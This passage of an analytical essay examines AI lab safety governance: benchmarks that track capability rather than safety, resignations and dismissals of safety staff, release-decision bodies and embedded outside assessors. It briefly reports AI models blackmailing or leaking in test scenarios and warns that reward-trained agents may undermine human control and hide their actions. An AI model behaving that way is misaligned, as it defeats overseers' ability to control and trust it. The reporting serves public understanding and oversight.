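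"Safetywashing" (2024) found that scores on about half of the safety tests it examined closely tracked models' general capability. A lab could improve its scores on those tests by training a larger model, without doing any safety research. On other tests, including those for sycophancy and knowledge of biological weapons, more capable models scored as less safe.

The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of test. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on a general knowledge test because it also depends on how often the model is right. A measure that isolates calibration had a 20.1% correlation with accuracy.

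A high correlation shows that a lab can pass off greater capability as greater safety. It doesn't show that safety research speeds up capabilities, because the safety team may not have caused the increase. But it does suggest how safety research could improve capabilities without anyone noticing. A team trying to raise a model's TruthfulQA score might do so by making the model more knowledgeable in general, and both the team and its managers might sincerely call this safety research.

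Ren's team used models such as Llama 2 and Llama 3, which are now several generations old, and most of the tests involved answering questions. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues ran four safety tests for agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one of these tests, R-Judge, a model judges whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. When they gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records, the correlation between models' scores and general knowledge was 0.71. When they counted only how often a model recognized safe records as safe, the correlation was 0.16. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models on the test's headline score.

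That figure of 0.16 was 0.85 when the researchers had tested only nine models. Ren and colleagues tested 26, so some of their individual figures may also be unreliable, but the gap between the top and bottom of their table is too wide to be due to sampling error.

The newer research also gives little reason to expect safety to improve by itself as models become more capable. In Wang's study, models with more general knowledge tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports preliminary evidence from several other tests that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses Ren's data on the tests that didn't track capability. Apart from three jailbreak tests,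 many of these tests barely correlated with one another, so a good result on one is weak evidence of good results on the others.

### Is some spillover worth it?

Anthropic argues that RLHF was real safety research despite its commercial value, because the company's later work on Constitutional AI and AI-written tests would not have been possible without it. Anthropic adds that a method that makes models both safer and more valuable gives other developers a reason to invest in safety. Ouyang and colleagues make a similar point about the "alignment tax", the loss of performance that a safety method causes. Developers may not adopt a method that greatly reduces performance, so making a model safe but unhelpful might not protect anyone.

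*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* argues that safety research can do harm by slowing a lab down. If researchers show that models need more safeguards but no government requires them, careful labs will adopt them and fall behind reckless ones. On this argument, a safety method with no commercial benefit could be more dangerous than a profitable one.

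Christiano also accepted some spillover because he expected most of the effective safety work to happen once researchers had systems close to being dangerous. He argued that holding back RLHF would have hidden how capable language models already were, and that progress would have been faster and more abrupt when people found out. A critic replied that it would be better still if everyone then agreed not to rush. Christiano's argument is weaker if such an agreement is likely, or if a few more years would have given governments time to prepare.

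Commercial usefulness is therefore not enough to condemn a safety project. It is more useful to ask, as Ren and colleagues suggest, whether the project addresses a problem that would remain in a larger model. Research on sycophancy would have passed this test in 2024, but research on common misconceptions would have failed.

How much sooner safety research brings powerful AI depends on how much earlier safety researchers develop a method than others would have, and how much the method speeds up progress in the meantime. If they developed a method a year early and it made progress 5% faster during that year, powerful AI would arrive about 18 days sooner. If others would have had the method within two months, it would arrive only about three days sooner. Christiano thinks the lead and the speedup were both small for RLHF, and Habryka thinks they were larger.

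The companies probably have evidence about both quantities. Emails and code from teams with no ties to OpenAI's group would show whether they were already working on something like RLHF. A lab could train one model with RLHF and an otherwise identical one with the best alternative, then compare how much customers use each and how often each produces output that embarrasses the company. Budget documents from Google and Microsoft would show which investments they made because of ChatGPT and which they had already planned.

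The claim that safety researchers benefited from getting GPT-3 and ChatGPT sooner also needs evidence. Earlier access helped them if the most useful safety results usually came within months of the models that made them possible. But if researchers could have got the same results from much older models, earlier access did little to make up for the lost time.

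## What happens when safety staff object, resign or are dismissed?

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman argued that the people who care most about an organization's quality are often the first to leave when it declines. They would also have complained most effectively, so their leaving can weaken the pressure to improve. One of his examples was Nigeria's state railway, whose service stayed bad after the customers most likely to force an improvement had switched to trucks. The government covered the railway's losses, so its managers had little reason to worry about losing those customers. A lab with billions of dollars from investors and plenty of applicants may have just as little reason to worry about a resignation.

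The option to resign can also make staff objections more effective, because managers listen more carefully to someone who might leave. This works only if managers believe the threat and want to keep the person. Suppose losing a researcher would cost a lab $20 million, and the delay she is requesting would cost $5 million. An executive who cared only about money would agree to the delay if the chance of her resigning over a refusal was above 25%. The same executive would refuse an analyst whom the lab could replace for $200,000, even if the analyst was certain to leave. Once someone has resigned, they can no longer use the threat of leaving to influence the lab.

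Hirschman saw a further problem with organizations that can do great public harm. An official who resigns over a war still lives in the country fighting it, unlike a customer, who can escape a shop's bad goods by going elsewhere. Such officials have more reason to stay as things get worse, and Hirschman thought they might stay far too long. He was thinking of members of Lyndon Johnson's administration who privately opposed the Vietnam War. Their colleagues treated them as official dissenters, which eased the dissenters' consciences and made their objections predictable. A researcher who thinks their own lab may cause a catastrophe is in much the same position.

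### The founders of Anthropic

In December 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving with a handful of colleagues for a new project that would probably focus more on research than on products. The group founded Anthropic the next year. Amodei later said in an interview that it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

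The departure of the OpenAI staff who founded Anthropic has had larger effects than any other. Anthropic published the first safety framework, and OpenAI published its own within three months. Hirschman's theory also predicts a downside, because OpenAI had lost many of the people most likely to object to its later decisions. It is impossible to know whether they would have delayed ChatGPT in 2022, though they did hold back the first version of Claude that year. Their exit also added a competitor to the race they were worried about.

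Anthropic also gave later dissenters another place to work. A safety researcher at OpenAI who can get a similar job nearby can more credibly threaten to leave, but is also more likely to leave without pressing their objections. *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster* (Brandom, 2026) reports that Anthropic was still attracting alignment researchers from OpenAI five years later, including Andrea Vallone, a senior safety research lead.

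### The threat that restored Sam Altman

OpenAI employees made the most powerful threat to leave in the labs' history to get Sam Altman reinstated as chief executive, not to advance safety. In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board did not give safety as its reason, although Fortune (2025) describes the episode as appearing to stem from internal disagreements over safety. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

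The threat worked because nearly everyone made it together and had another job waiting. Many of the signatories also stood to lose money if the company collapsed. Safety staff who want to slow a launch seldom have any of these advantages, and the value of their colleagues' equity may depend on the launch going ahead.

### Equity and silence

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that he had been disagreeing with the company's leaders and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Part of his complaint was about the computing power OpenAI had promised his team. By the end of the month, he had joined Anthropic to continue the same kind of research, and OpenAI's board had set up a safety and security committee.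 The resignations may have hastened the committee's creation, but OpenAI presented it in connection with a new flagship model it was starting to train.

Daniel Kokotajlo had resigned a month earlier. He had joined OpenAI hoping that it would invest more in safety research as its systems became more capable, according to VentureBeat, but came to distrust the company. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. If they refused, they could lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although his equity was worth about $1.7 million and made up most of his family's wealth.

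Vox reported on the terms in mid-May. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about them. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI such powers over employees' equity. Within about a week of the first story, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the promise not to criticize it. That summer, Anthropic said it had also begun removing non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreements.

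This is the clearest case of a resignation changing a lab's policy. Kokotajlo had objected to a particular clause, the documents proved that it existed, and OpenAI gave up very little by dropping it. Every employee with equity also had a reason to want it gone, whatever they thought about AI risk. A demand to delay a model would have none of these advantages.

OpenAI had used such terms since at least 2019, so the silence of people who left before May 2024 isn't evidence that they were content.

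### The right to warn

Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter in June 2024 titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They were current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and they argued that AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. They asked companies to do four things:

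1. Stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks.
2. Give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
3. Let current and former staff criticize the company openly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth request is the most contentious, since it would let an employee decide that the company's own procedures had failed. The signatories defended it by saying that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside the company, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline. The letter attracted much attention and helped put whistleblower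 law on legislators' agendas, but it didn't lead the companies to accept the four requests as a package.

All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. Two years later, more than a thousand lab employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* by name. Several of their executives signed too, so adding a name to it was a weaker test of whether staff feel free to speak than criticizing an employer by name.

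Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described how technology companies tend to break up idealistic teams. Executives lose interest in the team and cut its funding, some members speak out, and the company disbands the team while saying that its work is now everyone's responsibility.

### Speaking from outside

Former employees can put pressure on a lab by appealing to officials whose approval it needs. In April 2025 a group of former OpenAI employees and independent experts asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the company's plan to end its nonprofit's control of the business (background in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*). OpenAI needed both officials' approval, as Fortune explained. The next month it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

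The former employees knew what OpenAI had promised its early recruits, which probably made their argument more persuasive. But a coalition of California charities, foundations and labour groups had already asked California's attorney general to intervene, and Elon Musk was suing over the same plan. OpenAI still went ahead with a modified restructuring, so its critics got only part of what they wanted.

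Others left and started their own organizations. Kokotajlo started the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of how AI might develop. Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on whether it and the world were ready for AGI, resigned in October 2024, saying he wanted to publish more freely. He later founded an institute that campaigns for independent audits of frontier labs. Six companies have since agreed to hire auditors, but so many people were calling for audits by then that Brundage's influence is hard to separate from theirs. Steven Adler, another former safety researcher, now regularly comments publicly on the labs.

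People in these roles can say what they think, but they no longer see unreleased models or sit in the meetings where a lab decides whether to release one. Their knowledge of the lab also goes out of date, probably within a year or two at the present pace of AI development.

### The departures of February 2026

Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic was one of two researchers who resigned publicly within days of each other in February 2026. He warned that the world was in peril, and not only from AI. He described constant "pressures to set aside what matters most" and said he planned to study poetry and become invisible (Tech Brew, 2026). Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he didn't say exactly why he was leaving. He named no decision that Anthropic could reverse, so his letter brought public attention but no visible change.

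Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned because the company had begun to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She feared that the need for advertising revenue would weaken its promises to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing answers. She thought this was especially dangerous because of how people had confided in the chatbot. OpenAI went ahead with the advertisements. Hitzig's complaint was about privacy and manipulation rather than catastrophe, and it challenged a decision about revenue, which is among the hardest kinds for one resignation to change.

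The same month, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had moved the team's seven members elsewhere in the company. OpenAI had created the team in 2024 to promote its mission of making sure that AGI benefits everyone. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's chief futurist. No resignation prompted the change, so a lab can lose a safety-minded team even when nobody leaves.

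### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had handled sensitive information outside its established procedures. The three published a letter on 8 October, and the company responded the next day. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), OpenAI said that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" and that it does not fire people for raising concerns. A spokesperson also spoke of a pattern of misconduct that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch and CNBC reports.

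Each of the three described the dismissal differently:

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He said that OpenAI told him, but did not put in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, adds his account of a security guard taking his badge and walking him out.
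- Wang said that OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. She opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni, according to the letter, kept his managers informed about his work with other companies and took out sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

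The letter went to OpenAI's safety committees and its mission advisory council. The three denied in it that they had leaked to The Information, which had published an article on how OpenAI's newest models were harder to monitor. They also wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the work was under way. If that is right, OpenAI would find it harder to show that Korbak broke a clear rule, but it would not affect the allegation about Wang's email access.

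Later that month, OpenAI was reported to have checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Many people use disappearing messages out of habit, and messages that no longer exist can neither prove nor disprove a leak.

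OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, who received it, which rules they broke or whether they all did the same thing. It may have legal reasons for saying so little about former employees. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Achiam, who had left the company over the summer, agreed that safety researchers should not be free to disclose any technical secret they like. But he argued that whether such a drastic step was justified depends heavily on the kind of information involved.

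All three had posted on X in September in favour of pacing AI development or about safety concerns. That fits their belief that OpenAI was punishing them, but it is weak evidence, because many colleagues had also called for pacing and kept their jobs. Achiam stayed for months after he publicly criticized OpenAI's legal tactics against its critics in October 2025, when he said he might be risking his career. Stronger evidence would be how OpenAI treated capabilities researchers who committed similar breaches. The dismissals would look like retaliation if it had only reprimanded those researchers, while its explanation would be much more credible if it had fired them too.

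The dismissals could frighten other employees even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Colleagues know that three people who worked on safety lost their jobs for reasons the company won't explain in detail. Employees who aren't sure what is forbidden will probably talk less to outside evaluators than the rules allow. The three wrote that this was already happening, but their evidence seems to be what former colleagues told them, which outsiders can't check. In an internal memo that the company shared with TechCrunch, an OpenAI research leader praised the three's work and denied retaliation.

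They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting what outside auditors could see. OpenAI kept working with METR, and in mid-November it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR would be one of four outside groups working inside the company. That does not establish whether employees speak to those assessors as freely as Korbak did.

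Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, wrote to Altman on 29 October and asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Citing The New York Times, they also wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. This account is third-hand, but it damages OpenAI's claim that it listens to staff more than the dismissals do, because the employees warned specifically about monitoring, which OpenAI made compulsory only after the break-in.

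### David Robinson's essay

David Robinson's *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken* appeared in The Atlantic on 3 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026) points out that TechCrunch reported no connection between his departure and the dismissals. His complaint was also different.

Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led the safety team's work on transparency. He helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Express Tribune.

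He criticized OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, looking for problems and then strengthening the safeguards, which the company calls iterative deployment. He wrote that this approach depends on failures happening, and that the failures get bigger as the systems become more capable. He wanted labs to copy nuclear power and aviation, where several layers of protection and slow planning prevent one person's mistake from causing a disaster. He described his former colleagues as smart people who "try to make good choices" but couldn't take enough care while the company rushed from one launch to the next.

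OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that OpenAI had shelved a planned launch of a version of Astra that week after the model failed its safety tests. This shows that OpenAI does sometimes hold a model back, but Robinson's charge was that it finds too many problems late. Catching a dangerous model just before release is better than an incident afterwards, but a nuclear engineer would still ask why the model had got that far.

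Some readers objected that people who resign on grounds of conscience should disclose how much equity they have sold, since it is easier to have scruples after becoming rich. The objection raises a fair question about why Robinson left when he did, but doesn't address his argument about trial and error. So far his essay has drawn public attention. Its main proposal is a change of culture, which OpenAI could claim to be making for years without anyone being able to check.

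### Turnover and replacement

Resignations in the news can make safety staff seem to be leaving the labs faster than everyone else, even when they aren't. A list of names can't show how fast either group is leaving, because it doesn't include the number of people in each group. Suppose a lab has 2,000 people, 100 of whom work on safety. In one year, 15 of the safety staff and 400 of the others leave. Reporters write about six of the safety staff, who have published their reasons, and about ten of the others, who were founders or executives. Safety staff then account for more than a third of the departures in the news, although they make up only 5% of the lab and are leaving at a lower rate than everyone else (15% compared with 21%).

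Many people leave AI companies for reasons other than safety. Three leaders of the start-up Thinking Machines left for OpenAI in January 2026. Those who left OpenAI in August included its heads of ethics and safety and its chief futurist, but also its chief revenue officer, and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) attributed the changes mainly to strategy. Robinson wrote that his three and a half years made him one of the company's longest-serving employees, which mostly reflects how many people it has hired since he joined.

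In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had once had about 30 people working on AGI safety and that nearly half had left within several months. The investment firm SignalFire used career profiles to estimate in 2025 that 67% of OpenAI's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 80% at Anthropic and 78% at Google DeepMind. If both estimates are about right, OpenAI's AGI safety staff were leaving several times faster than its other employees that year. However, Kokotajlo was a critic estimating the size of a small group, and 2024 was an unusually bad year for departures. No lab publishes figures that would show whether the gap lasted.

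A count of departures also misses people who stay but stop working on safety. In July 2024 OpenAI's Preparedness team lost its leader, Aleksander Mądry, when the company moved him to research on AI reasoning, according to The Information's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*.

Much depends on what happens to the job afterwards. OpenAI filled some of these posts quickly and did away with others.

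| Who left the role | When | What OpenAI did next |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, head of language model alignment | Start of 2021 | Hired Leike from DeepMind to lead alignment |
| Leike and Sutskever, Superalignment | May 2024 | Broke up the team and gave the alignment work to John Schulman, who left for Anthropic in August |
| Mądry, Preparedness | July 2024 | Gave the team to two other safety managers; hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of preparedness in early 2026 |
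| Brundage, AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Broke up the team and moved its members |
| Achiam, Mission Alignment | Early 2026 | Broke up the team and moved its members |

When a lab hires a replacement from a rival's safety team, as OpenAI did with Leike and Scandinaro, the number of people working on safety across the industry stays the same. The replacement may be as worried and as able as the person who left, but needs time to earn colleagues' trust and has usually heard why that person left. The attraction-selection-attrition cycle applies here too. After several rounds of resignation and replacement, a lab could end up with safety staff who are good at their jobs but unlikely to quit over anything, and executives who knew this would have less reason to fear threats to resign.

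## Which formal powers make safety staff harder to override?

A threat to resign works only if executives want to keep the person making it. A formal power, such as a vote on whether to release a model, belongs to a post, so its holder can use it even if executives would not mind losing them. But companies often describe these powers vaguely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria, adapted partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. The median score for governance was 20%. A company that matched the best score on each criterion would have scored 75%.

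### Who decides on a release

At OpenAI, a panel of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results for a new model and recommends what to do. Under the April 2025 version of the company's Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leaders appoint the panel, and the chief executive or someone he chooses makes the decision, which the panel cannot block.

The board's Safety and Security Committee has more power. When OpenAI created it in May 2024, Altman was a member (Fortune, 2024), so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. He left that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. A year later, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to accept its restructuring, and it promised them that the committee could require safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own framework allowed the release.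 Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI did not mention training runs in its promise, although its worst incidents of 2026 happened during training and testing.

In November 2025 Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. The committee is not publicly known to have blocked a release. Outsiders can't tell whether it has never needed to use that power, has used it quietly, or is reluctant to use it.

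Under the policy Anthropic adopted in October 2024, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer both decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough, and they tell the board before going ahead. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic at 75% for having a senior executive in charge of risk, while the median company scored zero. Jared Kaplan, who became the officer that month, is a co-founder, so the chief executive could not easily ignore him, but he also has a founder's stake in the company's success. The officer's power also depends on the company's rules. Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause, so an officer who wants to stop can no longer cite that promise.

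The company also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and they choose their successors. The trustees elect some of the company's directors. Their share was designed to grow to a majority, which could replace the chief executive. The Trust chose Jay Kreps, a software executive, as a director in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. The trustees can't stop a model, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

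Google DeepMind's framework refers models that approach a danger threshold to internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council led by Shane Legg. The councils' members work for Google, and the framework does not specify what happens if Google's senior executives disagree with them. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would have given them more independence, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had turned them down.

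| Body | Who appoints it | What it can do about a model | Whether outsiders would learn of a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leaders | Advise | It cannot block |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board | Require safeguards or halt a release | Only if the committee or the company chose to announce it |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic | Approve or refuse, together with the chief executive | Only if Anthropic reported it |
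| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees | Nothing directly; it elects directors | It cannot block, but changes to the board are public |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Google | Review the model and approve a response plan | Only if Google reported it |

### November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal control of the company in November 2023. It could dismiss the chief executive, and investors had no vote. On 17 November, four of the six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. They told Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, only moments before the announcement. Nearly all the staff then threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days.

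The law firm WilmerHale, in a review for OpenAI's new board, concluded in March 2024 that the previous directors had acted within their discretion when they removed Sam Altman, although his conduct had not required it. But the directors couldn't make employees keep working there. Employees were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the company's collapse would have ended that deal. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, signed the letter demanding his return.

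The directors weakened their position by explaining so little. Helen Toner, who left the board afterwards, said six months later that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Some employees might have hesitated if they had known this then. However, WilmerHale found that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. The episode therefore shows that staff and investors can defeat a board, but not how they would react to a board that was clearly responding to a danger.

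Employees would also accept a delayed model more readily than a new chief executive. They can wait three weeks for a launch without losing their jobs or much of the value of their shares, so a committee that wanted a short delay would probably get it. If it wanted to hold back the company's most important model for a year, it might face the same opposition that led OpenAI to reinstate its chief executive in 2023.

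### Paul Christiano joins OpenAI's board

In September 2026, OpenAI put Christiano, one of its better-known critics, on the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety and security across all of OpenAI. He was formerly OpenAI's head of alignment research and had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, he also joined the Foundation's board and would attend meetings of the company's own board without a vote.

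In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. OpenAI had predicted that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, though he thought it could take anywhere from several months to several years. Automated researchers could then improve the systems they ran on, and six months of this might bring more algorithmic progress than the previous decade had. Companies were also training their agents to maximize reward, which might lead the agents to undermine human control and hide what they had done. He thought recent incidents showed that this risk was more than theoretical.

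He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These figures imply that the annual risk rises to an average of about 6% in the second and third years, if the world gets through the first. He described the numbers as his subjective beliefs, not the output of a model.

Christiano joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He said this was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices. He wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". But if the committee keeps its decisions confidential, outsiders can't judge his own work by that standard.

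After the appointment, Christiano remained a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests AI models, but would recuse himself there from all model evaluations and everything involving OpenAI. The government therefore lost the help of one of its most experienced people on that work.

### Outside assessors inside the labs

Outside assessors who work in a company's building can look for themselves, while a committee that meets occasionally depends on what the company tells it. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The six METR staff got company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic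 can require them to remove certain sensitive details but has no veto over their conclusions.

OpenAI followed in November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Altman had promised employee-like access in September, and the terms fell short of that. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* told readers plainly that its access was not comparable. The main terms differ between assessors:

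| Assessor | Access | What it can publish | What the lab can keep out |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Its own conclusions | Sensitive details, though METR can disclose that Anthropic removed them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Two reports, including the limits of its work | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
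| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models | A report on released models only | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |

METR's work at OpenAI will begin with the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and METR can choose what to investigate within that run. Goodfire will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought looked much like contract work. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is reasonable for a security hole that an attacker could use, but it is harder to justify for a finding about how the company makes decisions, which loses most of its value if it is held back until after a launch.

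The rules on talking to staff matter most for safety-motivated hires. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain these restrictions publicly as essential.

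Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help assessors find their blind spots. She complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss problems. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet existed for such work, and that it expected to deepen the relationships. But an employee with a serious complaint may not want the company to know they spoke to an assessor.

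Transluce's direct access to the Safety and Security Committee could matter more than publication. Transluce will give the committee its complete, unredacted findings and can take disputes over access directly to it. A worried employee's evidence could therefore reach people with the power to halt a release without passing through the managers who want to ship the model. OpenAI still decides whether to grant each request for more access, though Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

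METR's first report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points where another expert might have disagreed.

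In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic. It accepted that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. After an earlier review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) published an updated version of its opinion because it expected Anthropic to revise the report. These are signs that the reviews can affect what Anthropic writes, but not yet that they can affect what it trains or releases.

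Assessors have also examined Google's models, but in a shorter exercise. Between mid-February and mid-March 2026, METR examined the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company provided access to its most capable internal models, including their chains of thought.

### The comparison with bank examiners

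Amodei compared embedded assessors with the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison before METR had moved into Anthropic, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives them. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, which removes a financial conflict of interest but not the social one. METR also began as part of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, so some of the people checking OpenAI from different positions have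 worked together.

A bank examiner's legal position is very different from METR's. The examiner works for the government and has a right to see the bank's records. The examiner's agency can order the bank to change what it does, and the bank can't end the arrangement. However, examiners' findings are confidential, so the public usually learns of them only after something has gone wrong. METR can publish its conclusions but can't order Anthropic to do anything.

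Even examiners with legal authority can become too close to the banks they examine. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. His 2009 report described a culture in which staff deferred to their superiors and to the banks, and were afraid to speak up. Carmen Segarra, whom the New York Fed had placed at Goldman Sachs, lost her job in 2012 after refusing to soften a finding about the bank's policy on conflicts of interest. In her secret recordings, which ProPublica and This American Life made public in 2014, colleagues discussed how to avoid antagonizing the bank. The New York Fed denied dismissing her over the finding.

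These cases can't show how common capture is, but a 2014 study by Sumit Agarwal and colleagues comes closer. Federal and state supervisors in the United States take turns examining many of the same banks on a fixed schedule, so differences in their ratings are unlikely to come from differences in the banks. Federal examiners gave banks worse ratings than state examiners did and downgraded them about twice as often. The researchers thought that state regulators' concern for the local economy might explain part of the gap. Examiners' conclusions therefore seem to be affected by who they answer to, even when the rules and the bank are the same.

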